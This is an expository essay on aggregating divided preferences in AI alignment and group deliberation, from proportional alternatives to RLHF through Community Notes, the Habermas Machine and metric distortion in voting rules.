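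By lying, the forty have raised their favourite to exactly their 40 percent share. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that a group with a share w of the people can't push its favourite above (w + 1)/2, which is 70 percent for a group of forty. The limit is lower when rivals have more support. In this example it is u/(u + 1 − w) = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40 percent, so the forty can't gain any more.

This protects other groups from a minority that tries to take over, but it doesn't make honesty the best strategy. It also assumes that people care only about their first choice. The forty prefer B to A, and some of them might decide that lying isn't worth it, because their lie replaces B with A in all the answers where they don't get C.

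### Proportionality against popularity

No method can meet the proportionality condition and also always choose a Condorcet winner, because giving C some of the time means not always giving A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* lets a developer choose a balance between the two by multiplying each uᵢ by exp(βuᵢ) before converting the results into probabilities. At β = 0, the shares are as proportional as the method can make them. At β = 10, A would appear about 85 percent of the time in the running example, and its share approaches 100 percent as β grows further.

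The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of twenty films. The table shows how often people preferred the recommended film to one drawn at random. It also shows the lowest ratio, across the films, of how often a film appeared to how many people ranked it first.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
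| Proportional method, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Every film therefore appeared at least about half as often as its share of first choices, but general popularity was 18 percentage points lower. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite's share rose by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with β at 1.

The results for language models are much weaker. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about favourite colours, using simulated preferences of 1,000 people over ten colours. At β = 0, the lowest ratio was 0.09, compared with zero for direct preference optimization. They also simulated two groups, of 80 and 20 percent, that wanted different kinds of answers to ordinary requests. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.13 for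 direct preference optimization. When one wanted friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones, it was 0.50, compared with 0.38.

With only two kinds of answer, the theory allows a ratio of 1. The researchers say the gap between that and their result may be partly due to mistakes by GPT-4.1, which they used to classify the answers. For now, the film experiment is good evidence that the formula works when a system chooses from a short list, but the language model results show only that training can move a model in the right direction.

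### Raising the worst-off group

Proportional shares leave a small group with a small share. An older proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, ignores group size and tries to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes how Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, who published it in 2024, first estimated a separate reward function for each of several hidden groups. They then trained one language model to maximise the lowest average reward:

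maximise over π: the minimum over groups g of average r_g(y), with y drawn from π

Suppose each group in the running example gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and none to D. Always answering A gives the forty only 1 point. Always answering B gives everyone 2 points, and no policy can do better for both groups. Answering A half the time and C the other half would also give each group an average of 2 points. The result would be the same if one group had 99 members and the other had one.

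This protects the forty from the worst outcome, but a single model that always answers B shows no sign of the conflict between A and C. The method also requires scores that are comparable between groups. If the forty halve all their scores, they gain even though their ranking is the same. They look harder to please, and one of the best policies now gives C two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

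Later work kept the concern for groups but changed the objective or the training. In the same year, Ramesh and colleagues pursued the goal of serving the worst-off group without a separate reward model, and Zhong and colleagues compared several ways of weighing groups' welfare against each other. In 2025, Yao and colleagues estimated how beliefs are distributed within a population and trained a model to answer according to each belief. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* objects that most of these methods require developers to know which group each person belongs to, which they often don't.

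### A separate model for each person

A developer can also fit a model to each user instead of dividing people into groups. Gârbacea argued for this in June 2026. She cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalised models on a benchmark of writing and classification tasks, and software that serves thousands of small user-specific add-ons from one processor. In her view, personalising models this way helps users with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off.

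That is convincing for the length or tone of an answer, where one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else, but less so when A and C are rival plans for a town's budget. The town can adopt only one, so keeping separate models leaves the conflict to be settled elsewhere.

Personal models can also hide the conflict in the meantime. Suppose sixty residents ask their models about the budget and hear the case for A, while forty ask theirs and hear the case for C. No one's preference has been averaged away, but the residents can't see that the town disagrees. A shared ranking would at least show the forty that the published order isn't theirs, whereas personal models may leave both sides believing that any sensible adviser would agree with them.

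Gârbacea acknowledges much of this. She warns that common knowledge may erode if everyone gets their information from differently personalised systems, and that public debate needs some shared facts and frames of reference. She responds to the related objection that society would lose common standards for holding AI systems to account by saying that models can adapt within limits. Style and level of detail could vary freely, value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone.

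Someone still has to set these limits, and users may never learn that people disagreed about them. For example, Malaysians who give different years for their country's independence may each regard their own answer as fact.

Gârbacea also notes that shared models have a homogenising effect. She cites a study in which nearly 70 percent more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after extensive use of language models. If that result holds more widely, a single model can leave out disagreement and also reduce how much of it people express. She therefore wants personal models to expose users to opposing views.

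Seeing an opposing view doesn't tell a user how many neighbours hold it. To keep the disagreement public, a provider would also have to publish how its users' preferences divide, without letting anyone work out an individual's answers. That record of the split would give the town a shared reference again, even though residents' assistants give different advice.

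## Consensus statements and the views they leave out

A split of 60 percent for A and 40 percent for C doesn't show why a town's residents prefer either option. A group that wants to give its reasons usually publishes a text, which can explain more than a ranking or a table of votes. But members have to accept the wording, and the easiest wording to accept may omit whatever they dispute.

In the running example, sixty people rank the options A, B, C, D and forty rank them C, B, A, D. All 100 could approve the statement "D is the worst option". Someone who read only that statement and its 100 percent approval would think the group was united.

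### Statements that opposed groups both support

Polis is an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Its software groups participants who vote alike. The platform then favours statements with high approval in every group, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Huang and colleagues scored proposals for their AI constitution this way, multiplying the agreement rates of two groups.

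Under that score, "A should come first" gets zero, because none of the forty agree with it. Two statements that each have 70 supporters out of 100 can score differently. A statement supported by 70 percent of each group gets 0.49, while one supported by all of the sixty and a quarter of the forty gets 0.25.

Polis also shows how the groups differ. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this mapping of disagreement with systems that produce a single consensus statement. The map shows dissent that someone who reads only the list of shared statements will miss. But the map can also miss people who don't form their own group. A statement that ten of the sixty reject and everyone else accepts still scores 0.83.

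Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a related idea to decide which notes to attach to misleading posts. Users write the notes and rate each other's. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts how helpful rater u will find note n:

r̂(u, n) = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The rater's position is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. The product fᵤfₙ is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it "Not Helpful" if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between are labeled "Needs More Ratings".

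The software sets all these numbers to the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the i terms as on the f terms, so the model tends to explain a rating by viewpoint where possible. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that, as a result, a note that only one side likes gets a large fₙ and a small iₙ.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, the two sides sit at +1 and −1, and each rating is 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful. Fitting one note at a time, with the penalties counted once per rating, gives:

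| Who finds the note helpful | Raters on each side | iₙ | fₙ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 and 40 | 0.69 | 0.02 | Helpful |
| 75% of each side | 60 and 40 | 0.48 | 0.01 | Helpful |
| Only the first side | 60 and 40 | 0.26 | 0.49 | Needs More Ratings |
| Only the first side | 90 and 10 | 0.24 | 0.53 | Needs More Ratings |

Readers never see the last note, which 90 of 100 raters like, but they do see a note that 75 like. The model attributes the 90 raters' approval to their viewpoint, so more approval from the same side doesn't help. The label "Needs More Ratings" is therefore rather misleading, because the note needs support from the other side.

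This protects a minority from the majority's one-sided notes, but the minority can't get its own one-sided notes displayed either. When both sides reject each other's notes on a disputed post, readers see no note and no sign of a dispute.

The formula also captures only one kind of opposition. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X represents each rater's and each note's position with a single number to avoid fitting noise, and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. People who object for reasons unrelated to the main political division therefore don't count as a side. If a tenth of the raters on each side reject a note that everyone else likes, iₙ falls only from 0.69 to 0.61 in the simplified calculation.

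X publishes the Community Notes code and ratings, so researchers can reconstruct who disagreed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses fₙ to measure how polarised a note's ratings are. X could show a version of that number beside each note so that readers could see a little of the disagreement behind it.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes choose among texts that people have written, but a language model can write new ones from everybody's opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested such a system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

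Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted many candidate group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the candidates. The Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise majorities, picked the winner.
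4. Participants ranked several statements produced this way and wrote critiques of the one that came first.
5. The system drafted revised statements from the opinions and critiques. Participants ranked those too, then chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

In a separate test with 75 groups, one member of each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were trained and offered a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

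Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in about two-thirds of cases. Their own opinions also moved closer together, leaving groups less evenly split. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points, but didn't change in groups that only read each other's opinions. Majorities grew more often than minorities, in 29 to 32 percent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 percent.

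Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the minority influenced the text. They used software to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers, which they used to place it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then worked out which weighted average of the majority's and minority's opinions best matched each group statement. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than the minority's share of the group.

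This is good evidence that critiques change the text in the minority's favour, but it doesn't show that the minority's disagreement stays visible. If the majority's position is 0 and the minority's is 1, the revised statement averages 0.36. A group whose members all held a moderate view at 0.36 could have produced the same statement. Because the figure is an average, the minority in a particular group may also have had much less influence. Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method guarantees minorities nothing, since even a slim majority can decide which statement wins.

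### What critics and later work added

Several critics have questioned whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three objections from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never said people should organise deliberation to produce consensus, so a system built to maximise approval may work against deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each involve a judgement about what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

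The 2024 paper partly anticipates the charge that the machine forces people to agree. It says that a group statement can report a range of opinions, and that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair. This is a reasonable reply, but it also means that a high endorsement score may be weak evidence of what people believe.

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), discusses other weaknesses. The system counts votes that a model has predicted, so it treats people equally only if it predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Language models may do worse for people who don't write in standard English. In much larger groups, maximising approval could also produce short, bland statements with little content.

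One test with larger groups gives some support to these concerns. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life. Every model was worse at representing contributors who had said they thought their opinion was a minority one than at representing everyone else. The test didn't include the Habermas Machine's voting and critiques, so it doesn't show that those steps would fail at this scale.

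The follow-up suggests dividing large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding common ground first at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally across all of them. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. This process could still lose the views of a minority spread thinly across the tables. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and the organisers seat people at random, only about seven tables will have three or more objectors. If an objection needs three supporters to enter a table's statement, it would be left out of the other 93 or so statements before the second stage began.

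### Several statements instead of one

A group can publish a set of statements instead of forcing every view into one text. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) sets a standard for such a set, called balanced justified representation. It adapts the idea that a large enough subgroup with a common choice deserves to be represented in the set.

Suppose n people publish k statements. The standard requires a way to match each person to one statement, with as close to n/k people per statement as rounding allows, so that no group of n/k or more people has a shared reason to complain. A group has such a reason if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a level θ but each rates their own matched statement below θ.

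With 100 people and five statements, the result fails the standard if any twenty people share a complaint about it. Suppose everyone rates "D is the worst option" 3 out of 5, the sixty rate a statement of the case for A at 5, and the forty rate the case for C at 5. Five versions of "D is the worst option" would fail because the forty are a large enough group and all of them would rate the case for C higher. Three statements for A and two for C would pass.

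The standard therefore rules out a list of inoffensive statements if large enough groups would all prefer sharper ones. The list also roughly shows how many people hold each view, because each statement stands for about a fifth of the people. However, the list would need 34 statements to guarantee a place to a group of 3 percent, and few people would read a list that long.

A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), eases this problem by giving statements different costs within a total budget. If cost means length and the budget is 500 words for 100 people, a 100-word statement has to represent 20 people, but a 25-word statement only 5. A small group can therefore be represented if its statement is short enough.

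The method depends on a language model to write statements that suit particular groups, and on predictions of how people would rate them. Errors in either weaken the guarantee. Under the bound proved in the sequel, a group's shortfall in ratings can be as large as twice the prediction error plus the gap between the written statements and the best possible ones. If the prediction error and the gap are each half a point, a group's shortfall could reach 1.5 points and the method would still meet the weakened guarantee.

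### A veto in proportion to size

Some groups need a single statement, and a language model can write practically endless versions of it. Chooi and colleagues define which of these versions count as common ground by giving every subgroup veto power in proportion to its size, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

Think of a pool of possible statements in which some kinds are more common than others. A group T can block statement a if there is a set S of statements that everyone in T prefers to a, and

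share of the pool in S > 1 − (share of people in T) + ε

When ε is zero, a group of 30 percent of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the statements in the pool to it. A larger ε makes blocking harder. A statement's critical ε is the smallest value at which no group can block it, so lower is better and zero is best.

The result depends heavily on the pool of statements. The table applies the test to the running example, treating the four options as four kinds of statement. In the first pool, all four are equally common. In the second, 20 percent of statements favour A, 30 percent B, 40 percent C and 10 percent D.

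| Statement | Critical ε, equal pool | Critical ε, unequal pool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the equal pool, the forty can't block A, because they prefer only half of the pool to it and would need to prefer more than 60 percent. In the unequal pool, they prefer 70 percent of the statements to A, so they can block it, and the compromise B is the only statement left. Whoever chooses the model that writes the statements can therefore affect which vetoes succeed, even when nobody's preferences change. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the pool must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

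They see one advantage in letting the result depend on the mix of statements in the pool. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and people regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. The Schulze method ignores how many neutral statements there are, so the insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the proportional veto, 2 percent of the people can block it, because they prefer the other 99 percent of the pool to it.

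To find a suitable statement, the organiser draws a large number of statements from the pool, deletes the least favourite of a randomly chosen person, and repeats this with other random people until one statement remains. The number of statements required is large, but it doesn't depend on the size of the population. Finding a statement with a critical ε of at most 0.1 with 95 percent certainty requires about 10,800 statements under the formula in the proof. No person could read them all, so a model would have to predict most of the choices.

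Far smaller samples worked in the tests. Chooi and colleagues used a language model to play 100 voters with different backgrounds and to write 100 statements on each topic. They gave each voting method a random 20 voters and 20 statements, then checked its choice against the full hundred of each. These are the average critical ε values on the three most polarising topics:

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
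|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |
| Written by a model that knew only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0080 |

The veto method did best, which is expected because the measure was designed around vetoes. But the Schulze method's average was only about one percentage point at worst, so these tests don't suggest that the Habermas Machine usually picks statements a minority would want to block. The case for the veto rests more on its guarantee in unusual groups. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, a language model that knew only the topic wrote abortion statements with an average critical ε of 0.28, worse than a random choice, while the veto method stayed near zero.

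The standard voting methods came out in the same order on real ranking data from other subjects, although those data didn't involve people judging political statements.

### High approval with the dispute left out

A proportional veto keeps out statements that a minority strongly dislikes, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen statement mentions what the minority thinks. "D is the worst option" would do very well under any method that selects a single acceptable text, because both Polis groups fully support it, nobody prefers to deny it, and no critique could show it to be false.

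The results on abortion illustrate that a text can be acceptable to a group without containing any information about that group. The model given only the topic, and no one's opinions, produced statements about as hard to block as those the Schulze method chose.

High approval is therefore not evidence that disagreement is small. The Habermas Machine's results support this. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side of the issue rose from 23 to 39 percent. Members of about six groups in ten were still not all on the same side, although participants generally endorsed the group statements. In a third of the rounds, participants said afterward that their original opinion still expressed their view better than the final group statement.

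People may also approve the same text for opposite reasons. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses a measure from political science that can detect this. Participants rate reasons and rank policies, and the measure compares how similar each pair's ratings are with how similar their rankings are. A pair lowers the group's score if they want the same policy for opposite reasons, but not if they disagree about both the policy and the reasons. Publishing this score beside a consensus statement would show whether the approval reflects a shared understanding, but not what people still disagree about.

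### Publishing the minority's statement as well

A simpler remedy is to state the disagreement. Tessler and colleagues (2026) mention that a group statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. In the running example, it might read: "All 100 of us put D last. Sixty of us prefer A to C, and forty prefer C to A." Each side could then add its reasons, much as a court publishes a dissent beside its judgment.

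If all 100 people vote on the whole text, the sixty can weaken the case for C or vote for a draft that leaves it out. The minority therefore needs the final say over its own statement, while everyone approves the common part and the vote totals. The Habermas Machine already collects much of the material for a minority statement, because its participants write critiques of the first group statement. An organiser could then ask them which of their objections the revised version left unanswered.

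Someone also has to decide how large a minority must be to get a statement. A word budget like the one in the sequel to *Generative Social Choice* gives small groups a short statement and larger groups a longer one. But when only five people take part, publishing a lone objector's unsigned statement may reveal who wrote it.

Stating the disagreement might also harden it. The Habermas Machine brought opinions closer together with statements of common ground, but a text that sets out two camps may not. Tessler and colleagues suggest such a text as a possibility but report no experiment on it. The risk matters less to a group that wants to record its disagreement than to one trying to settle it.

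### AI agents in place of people

Collecting minority statements takes time, so some researchers have AI agents argue on people's behalf. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policymakers in which a failure to agree is a result worth reporting. A language model, or the user, first chooses characters with different backgrounds and ethical outlooks. Agents playing these characters make proposals and object to each other's. The system tracks which objections have been answered and which proposals survive. It then reports each position with its reasons and an assessment under several value systems, including the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals.

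Unlike a consensus statement, this format lets a policymaker see that the positions conflict and what each side would say. But the conflict is between characters that the system or its user has chosen. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that later steps cannot recover a viewpoint missing from the original set of characters. The debate rules can also remove dissent, because an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes the point. The paper gives no measurements of how well the reported disagreements match real ones, and warns against treating the output as a consultation with the population.

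Other experiments support that warning. Groups of AI agents can agree much more readily than people do. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), 1,241 of 1,244 three-agent groups reached a common answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared agents with people in 45 groups where everybody had spoken. Members of a human group all gave the same final answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for groups of chat agents. The second study used a reasoning puzzle, on which agreement may only mean that everyone has found the solution, so its results are weaker evidence about conflicts of values.

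Flechtner ran 1,980 discussions, each among five agents, on questions that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents started with about a third of the diversity of views found in the human assemblies. People's views usually moved closer together during discussion, but the agents' views moved further apart. Giving the agents different personalities didn't make them behave like the human groups. The agents' agreement and disagreement in these runs are therefore not a good guide to people's.

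Researchers have also tried to reproduce a real deliberative poll, in which a South Korean panel considered in 2017 whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents from panel members' initial survey answers. Among real participants who chose a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57 percent to about 59 percent. Both simulations instead ended with a majority against resuming. Support among one model's agents fell from 47 percent to 44 percent after three rounds of debate, and support among another's fell from 70 percent to 45 percent.

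Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, from September 2026, is the most detailed comparison with ordinary survey answers. Pew created AI respondents with detailed profiles and asked them the same questions it had used in three surveys of American adults earlier that year. The AI results differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average. The average error was about 16 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 15 for Black adults, compared with 12 for college graduates.

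An error of that size is larger than many minorities. A view that 10 percent of people hold could disappear entirely, or appear to have twice its real support. The AI respondents also made groups look much more uniform than they are:

| Group and answer | AI respondents | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who say billionaires' fortunes are bad for the country | 86% | 45% |
| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 95% | 58% |
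| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 97% | 42% |

In the survey, 41 percent of Republicans had an unfavourable view of Israel, compared with 4 percent of the AI respondents. A simulated debate between a typical Republican and a typical Democrat would have shown the disagreement between the parties but missed a large disagreement among Republicans.

Pew tested one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, and newer or better-prompted models may do better. But Pew could measure the errors only because it had asked real people the same questions. An organiser who relied only on simulated respondents for a new issue would have no such check, and would be least able to notice errors about small groups whose opinions rarely appear in existing surveys. AI agents can still help before a consultation, for example by suggesting objections to put on the questionnaire,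 but organisers need real people's answers to find out how many hold those objections.

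## Choosing one action while keeping the dissent on record

A group that knows the size of its minority still has to decide what to do. Suppose the 100 people in the running example are a town assembly choosing among budgets A, B and C, and D is the outcome if it adopts none by the end of the year. Sixty people rank A over B over C over D, and forty rank C over B over A over D. A ranking that leaves A, B and C unordered accurately describes their disagreement, but if the assembly stops there, the town gets D, which everyone ranks last.

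The best argument for a complete ranking is that some choices can't stay open, and a complete ranking always gives an answer. If the ranking is A, B, C, D and a court strikes down budget A in January, budget B replaces it.

### When the majority is probably right

The argument is strongest when the dispute is about a fact, such as which budget will balance. Condorcet's jury theorem then gives a reason to trust the larger side. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of picking the right answer of two, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

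Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. A group of 11 would be right about 75 percent of the time, and one person 60 percent.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, even when people vote in secret and never talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who share evidence, concepts or methods tend to be wrong together. Suppose everyone in the assembly relies on one forecast, which is sound four times out of five. Each person is right 70 percent of the time when the forecast is sound and 20 percent of the time when it misleads, which averages 60 percent. A majority of 101 people is then right almost exactly when the forecast is sound. That is 80 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if their votes were independent, and adding more people doesn't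 improve it.

The size of the majority can also mislead in this example, because about 70 percent of people agree on the right answer when the forecast is sound, while about 80 percent agree on the wrong one when it misleads. Someone who took a bigger majority as better evidence would trust the group most when it was wrong. If the assembly records which forecast each side relied on, it will know which decisions to revisit when a forecast turns out to be bad.

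Tests on AI systems give some idea of how often an outvoted minority is right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates among three AI agents on six sets of questions. The agents split two to one on 39.1 percent of the questions, and the dissenter was right in 25.5 percent of those splits. Always knowing when to side with the dissenter would therefore have raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. A classifier trained on features of the debates raised it by 1.7 points, while using a language model as a judge lowered it by 1.4. So the losing answers contained useful information, but most of it was hard to use when the group had to decide.

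None of this applies if the sixty and the forty disagree about who should pay and who should benefit. In that case, a bigger electorate only makes it clearer which side is larger, and the forty are overruled.

### What a single winner can cost

Researchers use metric distortion to measure how bad it can be to overrule people when their rankings don't show how much they care. They treat people and options as points in a space, where a person's distance from an option represents how bad that option is for them. Everyone ranks the options from nearest to farthest, and the voting rule chooses one using only these rankings, without the distances. The rule's distortion is the worst possible ratio of everyone's total distance from the chosen option to their total distance from the best option.

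Suppose there are two options, A and B, one kilometre apart. Fifty people stand at B and fifty stand midway, leaning very slightly towards A, so the vote is tied. If A is chosen, the first fifty must walk one kilometre each and the others half a kilometre each, or 75 kilometres in total. If B is chosen, the total is 25 kilometres. A tie-break that picks A therefore triples the total distance. Picking B can be just as bad, because the same votes could have come from fifty people at A and fifty midway who lean towards B. A coin toss gives an expected total of 50 kilometres in either case, twice the minimum.

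In the running example, sixty people prefer A to C and forty prefer C to A. If a share p of the people prefers the chosen option, everyone's total distance from it is at most 2/p − 1 times their total distance from the other option. For A, that limit is 2.33, reached when the sixty are midway between A and C and the forty are at C. For C, the limit is 4. If the assembly has only the vote to go on, A is therefore the safer choice, though it may still be the wrong one.

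With more than two options the bounds are harder to prove. In the table, a fixed rule is one that involves no chance.

| What the rule uses | Best guarantee known | No rule can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings, fixed rule | 3 | 3 |
| Votes on each pair only, fixed rule | 3.93 | 3.11 |
| Full rankings, with a lottery | 2.1248 | 2.1126 |

The best metric distortion guarantee for lotteries has improved quickly. It was 2.753 in 2024 and later 2.5, according to Shah (2026) in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. Shah lowered it to 2.1441 in August 2026, with proofs that he obtained from a language model and then checked. A month later, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) lowered it to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*.

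Lotteries lower the worst-case distortion, but people may find them hard to follow. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise in which a fixed procedure produces a short list and the winner is drawn from it with equal odds. This rule guarantees a distortion below 3, and a group could publish the list.

All these bounds assume that a kilometre counts the same for everyone. When there is no common scale, the usual remedy is to give everyone the same total utility across the options. Shah notes that even the best fixed rule then has a worst-case loss that grows with the square of the number of options.

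### Pairing people who disagree

One way to learn how much people care is to have them talk. Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026) analyse a simple version of this in *Deliberation via Matching*. For each pair of options, the organiser matches as many people as possible with someone who prefers the other option. The two people discuss the options and back the one with the smaller total distance from them both. The organiser then adds these joint choices to the individual votes.

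In the tied example, every pair has one person at B and one midway between the two options. The second person barely minds which option wins, so all fifty pairs back B. B wins by 100 to 50, and the assembly avoids the option whose total distance from its members is three times as great.

With two options and equal weight on votes and verdicts, the method's distortion is 2, compared with 3 for voting alone. Munagala and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can do better with the same information. With more options, they need a more elaborate rule, and the distortion rises to 3. Voting alone can also reach 3, but it needs full rankings, while their method needs only comparisons between two options at a time. In a large population, each person would probably have to judge only one pair of options and join only one discussion.

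The discussions can also overturn a majority. If the sixty stand midway between A and C and the forty stand at C, all forty pairs back C, which wins by 80 to 60. That is the right result, since the total distance from people's positions to C is much smaller than to A. But each verdict shows only which person cares more, not by how much. Suppose the sixty stand almost at A, so that each of them cares 90 percent as much as each of the forty. Every pair still backs C, which again wins by 80 to 60, although the total distance to C is now 57, against 43 for A.

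These results are theorems, not tested with real people. They assume that both people in a discussion reveal their true costs, and that neither changes their mind or gives way to a better talker. The organiser's question also matters. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) shows that if each small group reports only the option best for the group, the worst-case ratio stays at 3, whatever rule combines the reports.

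### The sixty and the forty under different rules

Back in the assembly, the town's budget depends on the rule it uses:

| Rule | Budget |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | A |
| Nash learning | A |
| A random member's first choice | A 60%, C 40% |
| Bargaining in random pairs | A 69%, C 31% |
| A random member's choice, unless everyone accepts a compromise | B if both sides like it enough, otherwise A 60%, C 40% |
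| Two-thirds of first choices | None, so the town gets D |

Nash learning is a way of training language models that skips the single reward score. It looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here P(π over π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. A model that always answers A wins at least half of its contests against any rival. A model that answers C one time in ten wins 49 percent of its contests against the first, because C loses to A by 60 to 40. Any departure from A therefore lowers the win rate against the first model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the method selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

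Nash learning mixes responses only when no option beats all the others, as in a tie or a majority cycle, so it preserves diversity less than its supporters have suggested. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three groups that each prefer a different response. The solution mixes the three in nearly equal parts, while a reward model would pick one. But if 51 people rank the options A, B, C, D and 49 rank them C, B, A, D, Nash learning always answers A. Readers can't tell from that answer how many people preferred another option.

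Nash learning does, however, have a strong theoretical defence as a way of choosing one action. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, where η measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. When η is large, the best policy's average utility can be about η/2 times that of Nash learning, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For a policy trained without restraint on a single reward model, the ratio can reach at least about η.

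Drawing a member at random and adopting that person's first choice gives each side influence in proportion to its size. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) gives this method a worst-case ratio of 3 − 2/n, or 2.98 for 100 people, so the gain over a fixed rule is tiny. The random draw also never picks B, because nobody ranks B first.

Bargaining doesn't necessarily find B either. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) study a process in which two random people negotiate, with the previous pair's result as the fallback. If the options lie on a line, the outcome is the middle one of the two favourites and the fallback. When the fallback is A, only two supporters of C can change the result, because someone who wants A has no reason to give it up. In the long run, the outcome is A 69 percent of the time and C 31 percent. Fain and colleagues prove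 that on a line, the expected total distance between people and the outcome is at most about 1.21 times the minimum. This is consistent with B never being chosen. If A, B and C are evenly spaced and everyone is located at their favourite, the total distance is greater for B than for A, though B halves the distance for the forty who favour C.

A lottery can lead people to compromise if compromising lets them avoid the draw. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) starts from the problem that a faction of 49 percent may be unable to influence any decision. One of its two methods lets people promise to back a compromise if others do too. If they don't reach one, a lottery decides, giving each faction power in proportion to its size.

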